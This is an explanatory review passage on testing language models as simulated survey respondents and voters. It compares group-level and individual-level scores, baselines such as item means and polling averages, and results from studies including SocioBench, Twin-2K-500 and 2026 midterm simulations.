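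*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on data from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in many countries. The test covers ten topics, such as religion and inequality, and more than 30 countries. The models received a description of each of 5,000 respondents and predicted that person's answers. The best models, including GPT-4o, predicted about 38.5 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for random guessing. Accuracy was generally lower for respondents in Africa than for those in Europe, North America and Oceania.

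SocioBench uses national surveys but tests predictions of individual people's answers. Random guessing is a weak baseline for this, because always predicting the most common answer usually does better. Lower accuracy for African respondents could also mean that they disagreed more with one another on these questions, which makes individual answers harder to predict. A stronger baseline can use the questions alone. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compares three recent models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small, with a method based on how similar the questions are in meaning, and reports that the models did not always do better.

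*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared models' predictions of survey answers with a baseline that always chose the most common answer to each question. The study covers five Western countries and Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Models received descriptions of about 60 words based on World Values Survey respondents, including their religion, trust in others and position on Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions. GPT-4o predicted 52.8 percent of 10,000 answers correctly, and the baseline scored 52.6 percent.

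Ziaei also divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers do. The most accurate model was a version of Tulu 3, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, that Ziaei had trained further on individual survey answers. It reached 57.9 percent accuracy with a ratio of 0.50.

| Country | Accuracy | Predicted spread divided by real spread |
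|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 53.5% | 0.87 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 |
| Brazil | 51.1% | 0.55 |
| Bangladesh | 62.9% | 0.33 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 |

The model was more accurate for Ethiopians than for Americans, but accuracy alone is misleading here because its answers for Ethiopians hardly varied. One question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Both the model and GPT-4o answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents who had that question, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44.

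A ratio below 1 can be reasonable, because a short description leaves much about a person unknown and the best single guess for each person therefore varies less than the real answers do. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses from these descriptions would have an average ratio of about 0.31. The ratios for Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria are lower than that, which suggests that the model did not use some of the useful information in the descriptions. The base version of Llama 3.1 showed no gap between Western and other countries, but the gap appeared after developers trained the model to follow instructions. The test had only six questions, so the figures for single countries are uncertain.

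### Training on response distributions

Ziaei's model learned from individual answers, but a model can also learn directly from the percentage of people who chose each option. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American surveys. The training moved the probabilities the models gave to the answer options towards the real distribution for each of 22 subgroups. They then tested the models on other Pew questions and on the General Social Survey. The table shows the average earth mover's distance for the largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

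| Prediction | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Model before training, with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Model after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Repeated samples of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row estimates the error that sampling alone would cause, so it is a realistic limit for any model. On the Pew questions, the untrained model covered 27 percent of the distance from the error of predicting equal shares to that limit, and the trained model covered 57 percent. On the General Social Survey, training raised the figure from 27 to 64 percent.

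In a smaller model, the improvement was nearly as large for subgroups that were not in the training data, such as age groups. Suh and colleagues also tested whether the subgroup's name affected the predictions. After training, predictions for a given level of education were usually closer to the real answers of people with similar education than to those of people with very different education. The untrained model did not show this pattern. The table does not show whether the trained models' predictions were closer to each subgroup's answers than the overall American result would have been.

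Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to whole countries in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, using the World Values Survey. They trained seven open models on 150 questions in 46 countries and tested them on other countries and other questions. They also ran a test that replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher values mean a closer match.

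| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with a random country name |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, questions used in training | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| Average of all five tests | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.786 |

The average gain was 0.210, and 0.173 of that gain remained when the country name was random. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from learning how people in general answer such questions, rather than how countries differ. The trained models responded to the country more than the untrained ones did, but their predictions still varied less between countries than the real answers do.

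Answers to new questions were harder to predict than answers from new countries. When a question was in the training data, so were the answers from 46 other countries, and a tester could use those as a forecast for a new country. Cao and colleagues report that a baseline of this general kind, which uses the most similar cases, usually did worse than their trained models.

### Starting from the national result

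Imam gave his model even more information to start from: it receives the national result and predicts how a subgroup differs from it. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 do the same in his comparison. The model was trained on more than 12 million published response distributions from about 40 European countries, but their sources are undisclosed. Imam's company sells a simulation platform based on the model.

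The table shows the average total variation distance for these models and for the baselines described in the previous section.

| Test | National figure | Last known gap | Statistical model | Imam's model | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 278 held-out questions | 0.0556 | 0.0554 | 0.0509 | 0.0449 | not tested |
| 400 distributions from recent opinion surveys | not reported | not reported | 0.0676 | 0.0608 | 0.0616 and 0.0607 |
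| 1,000 distributions for new questions | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.0468 | 0.0369 and 0.0331 |
| 2,145 distributions collected after the release of the open model | 0.0506 | 0.0405 | 0.0496 | 0.0458 | 0.0372 to 0.0388 |

On the opinion surveys, Imam's model and the Claude models did equally well. Imam's model predicted the direction of 84.3 percent of the subgroup differences that were too large to be sampling noise, compared with 76.8 percent for the statistical model. On new questions, the Claude models did clearly better, though their training data may have included some of the published results.

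Nearly all of the 278 held-out questions come from survey series that were also in the training data. Outside those series, Imam's model was less accurate than the unchanged national figure. In a study of attitudes to migration, for example, the model's distance was 0.0508, compared with 0.0422 for the national figure. So the national figure is the safer prediction for an unfamiliar survey until the model has proved more accurate on some of that survey's questions.

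Imam's small distances are consistent with Pew's large errors because Imam's model started from the national result, while Pew's had to produce one from thousands of simulated people. On a question with four options, a distance of 0.0449 is an average error of about 2.2 percentage points per option. Copying the national figure for every subgroup gives an error of about 2.8 points, so the model reduced the error by only another 0.6 points.

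Suppose 60 percent of a country and 66 percent of its young people support a policy. A model that is given the national figure and adds 3 points for young people predicts 63 percent, which is 3 points too low. A model without the national figure might predict 80 percent for the country and 86 percent for young people. Its prediction for young people would be 20 points too high, even though it predicted the 6-point gap between them and the country exactly.

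In a simulation of a planned metro closure, the predictions of Imam's model depended strongly on whether it received a conventional estimate. It predicted that 11.8 percent of affected passengers would change their behaviour when given the estimate of 9.3 percent, and 45 percent without it. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody knows which prediction is closest.

The tests also differ in their questions, countries and methods, so the national result may not explain the whole gap between Pew's and Imam's errors. Pew notes that asking a model for a group's overall result is generally more accurate than simulating the group's members, but it chose digital twins to find out where the simulation goes wrong.

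Pew's model would probably have made large errors about some subgroups even with the national results in its prompt. In its simulation, 86 percent of Democrats and 9 percent of Republicans thought it was bad for the country that some people have fortunes of a billion dollars or more, but the actual figures were 45 and 14 percent. Shifting both groups by the same amount to match the national result would still leave a gap of 77 points between the parties, when the actual gap was 31.

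## Testing both levels on the same people

Group and individual scores from different studies are hard to compare because the questions, models and prompts differ. A tester can avoid this problem by predicting the answer of every respondent in one survey and scoring the same predictions at both levels. For the individual score, the tester compares each prediction with that person's own answer, separately for each country and item, so that knowing how countries or questions differ cannot raise the score. For the group score, the tester averages the predictions for each country and compares these averages with the real ones. If the group score is good and the individual score is poor, the difference can only come from the level at which the predictions were scored.

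The group score in this design measures the average of many simulated people, so it does not show how well the model would forecast a country's percentages directly.

### What the country name adds

Wang ran this test on the European Social Survey, using 685 respondents from each of 30 countries and 42 items on subjects such as trust, immigration and happiness. Two open models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), answered every item for every respondent, once with a persona prompt and once with a forecasting prompt. The full description of a respondent contained 20 facts, including country, age, education, income and position on the left-right scale.

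To find out which facts mattered, Wang also gave Qwen shorter descriptions. With only gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation between predicted and real country means was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone did equally well. The full description reached only 0.44, so the extra facts clearly didn't help. The drop is weak evidence that they did harm, because two identical runs typically differed by 0.06.

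Nearly all of the group-level success therefore came from information that is the same for everyone in a country and cannot distinguish one Finn from another. The individual scores were correspondingly low, with a median correlation within countries of at most 0.028 in the four combinations of model and prompt. This means that the predictions explained less than 0.1 percent of the variance between people. For Qwen, asking for a persona rather than a forecast made no detectable difference. Llama gave too many unusable answers to the forecasting prompt for a fair comparison.

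The descriptions did contain useful information. A simple regression on age, gender, education, income and left-right position reached a median correlation of 0.210 within countries, although it had the advantage of being fitted to people's real answers to the same items.

Part of the low individual score comes from how Wang collected the answers. The models' answers were partly random, and when he repeated a run, 95 percent of the variation between simulated people in the same country was random. If only 5 percent of the variation is reproducible, a rough calculation from his figures suggests that averaging many answers for each person would raise the correlation by a factor of about 1/√0.05, or 4.5, to roughly 0.12, still well below 0.210. But a tester who wants the best prediction for each person would do better to average several answers than to use one.

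Even when the model predicted a country's averages well, it could not necessarily predict the people in it. For Switzerland, the correlation between the real and predicted averages of the 42 items was 0.91, while the average correlation for individuals was 0.014. Israel had a lower correlation for the averages, 0.75, but the highest one for individuals, 0.077. Across the 30 countries, the two scores correlated at −0.21, with a 90 percent interval from −0.49 to 0.10. The individual scores are all so close to zero that their order means little, but there is no sign that they rise with the group scores.

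An individual score can be too high if the descriptions given to the model overlap with the questions. In Wang's first version of the test, the descriptions included seven such facts. One was how many people the respondent could discuss intimate matters with. Predictions for that item correlated with the real answers at 0.85 before Wang removed the overlapping facts and at 0.04 afterward.

### Wrong countries and unlabelled scales

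The models might have told countries apart by the mix of people in each sample, such as their ages and incomes, rather than by the country's name. To test this, Wang gave each respondent a wrong country and left the rest of the full description unchanged, which would have had no effect if only the mix of people mattered. On the 29 items whose scale runs in the same direction as the question, the predictions' median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong name, so the model used the name. With a wrong name, its predictions matched the named country barely better than the real one, so it did not simply switch to the named country's answers.

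The descriptions without any name still included categories of education and marital status that are more common in some countries than in others. A text classifier could identify the country for 29 percent of them, compared with 3 percent by guessing. The correlation of 0.40 for these descriptions may therefore partly reflect clues to the country, and not only age and income.

A second experiment explained why Qwen ranked countries backwards on 11 items. On 13 of the 42 items, a low number means more of what the question asks about, for instance 1 for strong agreement. Human respondents saw labels for these numbers, but most of Wang's prompts gave only the range. Ten of the 11 backwards rankings were on these 13 items.

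Wang repeated 22 of the items with both ends of the scale described in words. Without these descriptions, adding the country's name improved the ranking on ordinary items but worsened it on reversed ones. With the descriptions, the name improved the ranking on all the ordinary items and on 8 of the 10 reversed ones in the main comparison. The median correlation across country means was 0.65, compared with 0.32 in a run with numbers only. The model had apparently associated the right attitudes with the countries but misread the direction of the scale.

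Labelling the scales with words also raised the median correlation within countries on these 22 items from 0.010 to 0.079. The very low individual scores in the main test are therefore partly due to the unlabelled scales.

Even a model that ranks countries well may not be the best way to predict their survey results. Predicting each country's average from its neighbours' results gave a median correlation of 0.55 and a typical error of 5.6 percent of the scale, while Qwen with full descriptions had an error of 18.0 percent. The neighbours' average was closer to the real level than Qwen's predictions on 41 of the 42 items. The two methods are much closer in how well they rank countries, and the model might do better than the neighbours' average with labelled scales.

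Both models are small and date from 2024, and all the prompts were in English. Wang's results show that group and individual scores can be almost unrelated, but they don't show how well a large current model would do on either.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

A low individual score can mean that the model missed something about the person or that the person's answer was partly random and nobody could have predicted it. Ahn and colleagues separate these explanations by splitting each answer into parts.

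A person's answer to a question consists of the item mean and the person's deviation from it. The deviation has a stable part and noise. The stable part combines a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than others to most questions with a preference specific to the person and the question, such as liking jazz more than most people do.

The table shows this for three invented people who answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The first answer is the sum of the four columns before it. The second answer, given a few weeks later, has the same stable parts but new noise.

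| Person | Question | Item mean | General tendency | Specific to this question | Noise | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 6 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 10 | 10 |
| Ana | 2 | 4 | +1 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ana | 3 | 5 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Chloe | 1 | 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
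| Chloe | 2 | 4 | −1 | +2 | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| Chloe | 3 | 5 | −1 | −2 | +1 | 3 | 3 |

A model that predicts 6, 4 and 5 for all three people is wrong by 1.6 points on average. It scores 84 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, although it has no information about Ana, Ben or Chloe.

Real data contain only the answers, so a tester has to ask people the same questions twice to be able to estimate the size of each part. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the correlation between people's first and second deviations equals the stable share of the variance. This correlation is 0.83 in the table, and it was 0.612 across 49 questions in Twin-2K-500, the data set with repeated answers.

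This stable share of 61.2 percent is the test-retest ceiling for the variance in deviations. A person's own earlier answer explains less, about 37 percent (0.612²), because it also contains noise. The ceiling applies to these questions and an interval of about four weeks. It would be lower over several years because more people would change their minds.

Of the 61.2 percentage points, 6.4 come from general tendencies and 54.8 are specific to the person and the question. A description of someone's general tendencies can therefore capture only a small part of what makes their answers different.

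### How much of the deviation models predict

Ahn and colleagues scored models on four data sets: Twin-2K-500, the Megastudy, an election survey and SocSci210. The Megastudy consists of 19 studies in which people from the same pool as Twin-2K-500 answered new questions, and Ahn and colleagues used 18 of them. The election survey is the one that Argyle and colleagues used with GPT-3. SocSci210 is a collection of social science experiments. Ahn and colleagues ran the released model themselves for SocSci210, and scored predictions that earlier teams had released for the other three.

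| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, experiments not used in training | Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its definition varies between data sets, so figures are comparable only within a row. The last column is the squared correlation between predicted and real deviations. On Twin-2K-500, the model's 5.3 percent is about a twelfth of the ceiling.

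The item-mean baseline had higher accuracy in all four data sets. The models still made some use of the descriptions. When the researchers matched each Megastudy participant with the predictions made for someone else, the explained variance fell from 4.4 percent to almost zero. But GPT-4.1's average prediction for an item was typically 8.6 points away from the real average on a scale from 0 to 100, and these errors outweighed the little it got right about individuals.

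If a tester corrected the averages but kept GPT-4.1's predictions of who is above or below them, the corrected predictions would beat the baseline only slightly, because explaining 4.4 percent of the variance reduces the typical error by about 2 percent.

### Richer descriptions and fine-tuning

With an empty description, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 percent of the variance in the Megastudy deviations. Demographic facts raised this to 2.2 percent, and the full record of a person's earlier survey answers and test results to 4.4 percent. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.2 and 3.4 percent.

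A ridge regression (a standard statistical method for data with many variables) on the same records explained 9.0 percent in the Megastudy and 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500. The records therefore contained considerably more information than the language models extracted. But the regression could learn from other participants' answers which facts are relevant to each question, while the language models had to infer this from the wording.

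The models did much better when the records were closely related to the question. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for policies, GPT-4.1 mini predicted variation specific to person and question that amounted to 13.4 percent of the variance in deviations. On 29 other questions, the figure was 0.4 percent, even though people's answers were about as stable.

A tester who checked only the spread of the predictions would have wrongly counted fine-tuning as a success. After a team trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its Megastudy predictions rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the predictions matched the differences between people less well, with the share of variance explained through question-specific differences falling from 4.3 to 1.7 percent. The average error on item means also rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points.

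A model fine-tuned on SocSci210 explained 7.6 percent of the variance in experiments it had trained on and 0.7 percent in new ones. GPT-4o mini, without that training, explained 1.8 percent in the new experiments. A test of a fine-tuned model therefore has to use new studies, not only new people in the same studies.

### Whether the item-mean baseline is fair

The item-mean baseline uses other people's answers to the question, which the language model doesn't get. Ahn and colleagues cite a study that left out such baselines for this reason.

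The comparison is fair if the person using the model would have those answers, as when a company fills in answers that some respondents skipped, or a researcher surveys half of a sample and simulates the rest. Both could use the average instead, so a model that is no more accurate than the average has no value for predicting individuals.

If nobody has answered the question yet, there is no average to use, so predicting less accurately than the average would is no reason to reject the model. But unless the question is impossible to ask, a small pilot can estimate the average well enough. The typical error of predicting a new person's answer from the average of *n* others is √(1 + 1/n) times the error of predicting from the true average, so with ten respondents it is only 5 percent larger.

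For questions that cannot be piloted, the tester can compare the model's predictions when given the person's description with its predictions when given an empty one. The tester can also use the explained variance in deviations, because neither the model nor a rival predictor can raise it by knowing the item mean. Calculating it still requires real answers.

### Larger models and a stronger baseline

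*When Synthetic Users Fail* extends the two-level test to larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The researchers used 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Their main baseline was a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among people with similar demographic traits. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half.

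On the American questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came very close to the real distribution when it stated percentages, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.017. Its most likely answer was correct for 58.9 percent of individuals, the same as the lookup table's, which no AI model beat. Even a logistic regression trained on thousands of real answers did only slightly better with these demographic facts, reaching 62.2 percent.

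On the World Values Survey, Claude's distributions were still fairly close, with a divergence of 0.037, but only 27.7 percent of its individual predictions were correct, compared with 38.8 percent for the lookup table. The other models were 12 to 22 percentage points below the table. These gaps look larger than they are because many questions have ten options, and a prediction of 7 counts as wrong if the person chose 8. Claude's average error was 1.84 scale points, and the table's was 1.74.

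The same predictions also exaggerated differences between groups. When Claude gave single answers, the predicted gap between the most different groups was typically 2.3 times the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. It picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50 and 72 percent of comparisons, respectively.

Some exaggeration is unavoidable when a model gives each person's most likely answer. If 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another say yes, the best guesses are yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, which turns a gap of 10 points into one of 100. Such predictions are reasonable for individuals but unsuitable for comparing groups. But this effect probably does not explain the worst cases. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variance in Americans' actual confidence in banks but up to 67 percent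 of the variance in the simulated answers. Among real respondents, between 13 and 24 percent of people in every political category had a great deal of confidence, so the best guess would have been nearly the same for each category.

### Political questions

Conversely, a model can make useful individual predictions but poor group estimates. In the working draft *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had about 30 models answer 30 policy questions in the role of respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, using descriptions that included party and ideology. The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, matched 72.1 percent of individual answers and made 35 percent fewer errors than always predicting the majority opinion.

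These two figures imply that the majority baseline was right about 57 percent of the time. That is surprisingly low for a set that includes questions on which most Americans agree, such as background checks for gun buyers. The baseline might have given the same answer to all 30 questions instead of each question's own majority answer, and the draft's definition doesn't specify which. If a baseline that used each question's majority answer were right 65 percent of the time, the model would have made 20 percent fewer errors than that baseline, not 35 percent fewer.

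Even then, the models would have predicted something about individuals, which fits the other evidence. Ahn and colleagues also got their best results on the policy questions in Twin-2K-500 and the election survey. Party and ideology are closely related to opinions on abortion, guns and immigration, and Shor and colleagues report that the models relied heavily on party.

The same answers produced much less impressive group estimates. Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of public support for a policy were off by 10 percentage points on average, and it got the majority wrong on five of the 30 questions. For a typical question, its error was 12 points among Democrats, 16 among independents and 24 among Republicans. Errors about individuals did not cancel out, because the model tended to make the same mistake about many people with the same party affiliation.

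Shor and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls sharply for rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 only partly support this. The average error was smaller for Black Republicans (27 points) than for all Republicans (30 points). However, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted the majority opinion on only half of the questions for Black Republicans, compared with 80 percent for all Republicans. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so some of the actual majority opinions are uncertain.

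The models also ranked differently at the two levels. Mistral Small, with 22 billion parameters, predicted 71.8 percent of individual answers correctly, compared with 70.2 percent for Gemma 2, with 27 billion. But Mistral's error in predicting the public's support on a typical question was 12.6 points, compared with 6.5 for Gemma.

### The 85 percent figure again

Park and colleagues got their figure of 85 percent by dividing the simulations' accuracy by participants' agreement with their own answers two weeks later. This accounts for noise but gives full credit for predicting the most common answer. The revised paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports the figures needed to correct for this. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap each method closes between the score for always predicting the most common answer and participants' agreement with themselves.

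| Prediction based on | Correct answers | Divided by retest agreement | Distance covered from baseline to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned open model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

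With the revised paper's baseline and retest agreement, a normalised score of 85 percent corresponds to about 67.6 percent correct answers, which is 41 percent of the way from the baseline to the retest agreement. That is much less than the headline 85 percent, but still a clear improvement. No prediction that is the same for everyone can beat 59.3 percent in this sample, so any accuracy above that requires information about individuals.

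A normalised score can even hide that a model does worse than the baseline. In Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 mini reached 89 percent of people's agreement with themselves. Predicting the average answer to each question reached 93 percent, because people's answers to those questions were so close to the average.

A predictor can match people's answers more often than people match their own earlier answers, so the last column is not a share of the best possible score either. If someone answers yes to a question 80 percent of the time and no otherwise, two of their answers will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but always predicting yes will be right 80 percent of the time.

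Park and colleagues' revised results are the best evidence here that rich information can produce real individual predictions, and they limit how far Ahn and colleagues' conclusions apply. The interviews asked about people's lives and their views on society. The survey answers came from the same questionnaire as the questions to predict, with questions that overlapped too much removed, so the simulations often had information about closely related opinions. The same information did not help with economic games played for real money, where the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own repeated choices.

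Fine-tuning helped in this study but hurt in the two comparisons by Ahn and colleagues. A likely reason is that Park and colleagues trained their open model on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. The item-mean baseline has the same advantage. Decision trees, a conventional statistical method that also has it, reached 72.6 percent using demographic facts and the other survey answers.

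### What a group score says about individuals

A good group score only supports predicting that every member of a group will give the group's answer. The survey already shows how accurate that would be. As calculated earlier, if nationality accounts for 10 percent of the variance, even perfect country means correlate with individual answers at only 0.32. A higher group score cannot raise this limit or show which people differ from their group.

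Wang's results with labelled scales therefore support the claim that a small model can rank European countries roughly correctly on many questions, but they don't justify using it to predict whether a particular pensioner in Finland trusts the police, even though trust in the police was among the items on which it ranked countries best.

To support a claim that a model can predict individuals' preferences, testers should measure how well it predicts differences between people in the same group, using the kinds of questions and personal descriptions that the user will have. They should report how much the predictions improve on guessing the mean answer to each item, or how strongly they correlate with people's answers to each item within a country. A model that is told someone's party may score well on predicting their view on gun control, but that would not show that it can predict the same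 person's choices in an economic game.

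## Testing predictions against votes

Votes, like the Eurovision points discussed earlier, are real choices. They help decide who governs or what a city builds, whereas a survey answer commits nobody to anything. An election also produces a public result that no polling company controls. But a vote count is a different kind of reference from a survey, so a tester who treats it as another distribution of survey responses will misread the score.

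### What a vote count records

Because ballots are secret, official results give only totals for a country, a region or a polling station, so they can test group-level predictions but not individual ones. Testing individual predictions requires a survey that asked people how they voted. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) uses such a survey to score predictions of both individual respondents' votes and the parties' shares in the 2017 German election. Claimed votes contain errors, since some people misremember their vote or say they voted when they didn't. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares its simulation of the 2021 Czech election with both the official result and the claimed votes in a survey of 3,880 people.

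Elections count only the preferences of people who vote, so a model can predict the preferences of a population correctly and still get the election result wrong. Suppose half of a country's adults are young and half are old, and party A has the support of 60 percent of the young and 40 percent of the old. A perfect survey of adults would show a tie. But if 40 percent of the young and 80 percent of the old vote, party A gets only 46.7 percent of the vote.

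Neruda and colleagues build turnout into the forecast. For each respondent, the model states a probability of voting and a probability for each party if the person votes:

weight for a party = P(person votes) × P(party, if the person votes)

Each party's predicted vote share is the sum of its weights over all respondents divided by the total for all parties, which gives 46.7 percent in the example. The method depends on realistic turnout estimates. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the four models, gave 61 percent of the respondents no chance of voting, so its forecast was based only on the other 39 percent.

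Pollsters who interview real people have the same problem. Before the November 2026 US midterms, polls put the Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national vote for the House of Representatives, but the Democrats won it by about 14. Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) attributes most of this miss to the models pollsters use to decide who is likely to vote, and finds that the samples looked politically representative. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) says it is too early to identify the cause, because data on who voted take time to compile.

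A party or candidate also stands for many policies, and someone may vote for a party while disagreeing with much of its programme. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model recommended a party to German voters based on their positions on three issues. The model recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of them, although just under 15 percent had voted for it, and its recommendation matched the actual vote for only about a third of voters. The model was giving advice rather than forecasting votes, but the result shows how far off a forecast could be if it only added up people's opinions on issues.

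The voting rule then turns votes into an outcome. In the Australian state of Victoria, voters rank the candidates. If candidates A, B and C are the first choice of 40, 35 and 25 percent of voters, C drops out. If 80 percent of C's voters prefer B to A, B then wins by 55 to 45, although a perfect forecast of first choices would have put A ahead. In *Forecasting the 2026 Victoria State Election with Silicon Sampling*, Alexander therefore has models fill in a complete ballot for each simulated voter in the state's 88 seats.

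### Why to report both winner and margin

Suppose the real result is 52 to 48.

| Forecast | Error in the leading party's share | Error in the margin | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 to 51 | 3 points | 6 points | Wrong |
| 70 to 30 | 18 points | 36 points | Right |

The first forecast is much closer to the result but predicts the wrong winner. The second looks better if a test reports only winners, but if the test reports only the error, readers can't tell that the first was wrong about who would govern. A report also has to state whether its errors are in shares or margins, because with two parties the error in the margin is twice the error in either party's share.

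Something similar happened to real polls in 2026. Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* compares the final polling averages in 12 Senate races with provisional results. In South Carolina, the polls had the Republican ahead by 1 point, but the Democrat won by 4. In Georgia, the polls had the Democrat ahead by 9, and he won by 18. The error was almost twice as large in Georgia, but only the South Carolina polls had the wrong winner.

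Forecasters usually combine the errors from several races into the *root mean squared error*:

RMSE = √((1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

Here xᵢ is the actual margin in race *i*, yᵢ is the predicted margin and *n* is the number of races. Squaring gives large misses more weight than they have in the mean absolute error. In those 12 races, the polls had a mean absolute error of 4.75 points and a root mean squared error of 5.5 points.

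The measure can also be split into two parts:

RMSE² = (average error)² + (spread of the errors around their average)²

All 12 polling averages were too favourable to the Republicans, so the average signed error is also 4.75 points, and the spread around it is only about 2.8 points. Most of the error was therefore shared by all the races, which makes them much weaker evidence than 12 independent races would be.

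Election forecasts have two natural baselines. One is the last result in the same place, which is free to obtain and often hard to beat where voters' loyalties are stable. The other is the average of the polls available on the day of the forecast, since including later polls would make the comparison unfair.

### Simulated voters in the 2026 midterms

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) tested simulated voters in 14 competitive races. Verasight drew 1,000 personas per state from a population table with 21 million combinations of traits. It had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election result and recent figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then gave a probability for each persona's vote. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day. The spread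 in the third row is calculated from the two figures above it.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error of the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in the Republicans' favour | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Spread around the average error | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners named correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls did better on every measure, but the number of winners predicted correctly barely distinguishes the two methods. Tossing a coin for each race would get at least 9 of 14 right about one time in five. The difference in margins is more informative, but it also comes from a single election. In a year when polls underestimated Republicans, as in 2016 and 2020, forecasts with the same lean as Verasight's might have been more accurate than the polls.

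Verasight also compared the simulated voters with subgroup results from a large voter poll by CNN. The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but underestimated their size. It was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A description based on party and the previous election contains little useful information about such people.

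Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The lead author writes Strength In Numbers, which runs polls with Verasight. The forecasts were frozen in advance, so nobody could adjust them to fit the outcome. But Verasight designed the simulation it was testing, and a company that sells simulated polls might have built a better one.

*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), a study of the midterm House vote, erred in the opposite direction. It gave simulated voters biographies and memories of important events, and gave some of them news to read. The AI model then worked through the questions on turnout and candidate in stages, as survey researchers think people do. A statistical model turned the answers into national and district estimates. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 points in the polling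 average.

The study interprets this gap of 10 points as a leftward bias. But as of 11 November, Pew Research Center put the Democrats' lead in the vote at a little under 14 points, so the simulation was about 5 points too high and the polls were about 5 points too low. Both predicted the right winner. Using the polls as the reference made the simulation's error look twice as large as it was and hid the polls' own error.

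Averaging the two would have given 13.7 points, almost exactly the real lead, but nobody could have known beforehand that the errors would cancel. There is also no standard correction for simulated voters, since Verasight's leaned too far towards the Republicans and those of Jonaitis and colleagues leaned too far towards the Democrats in the same election. The personas who read news favoured the Democrats more than those who did not, though the difference is quite uncertain, so the contents of the prompt may change the result by several points.

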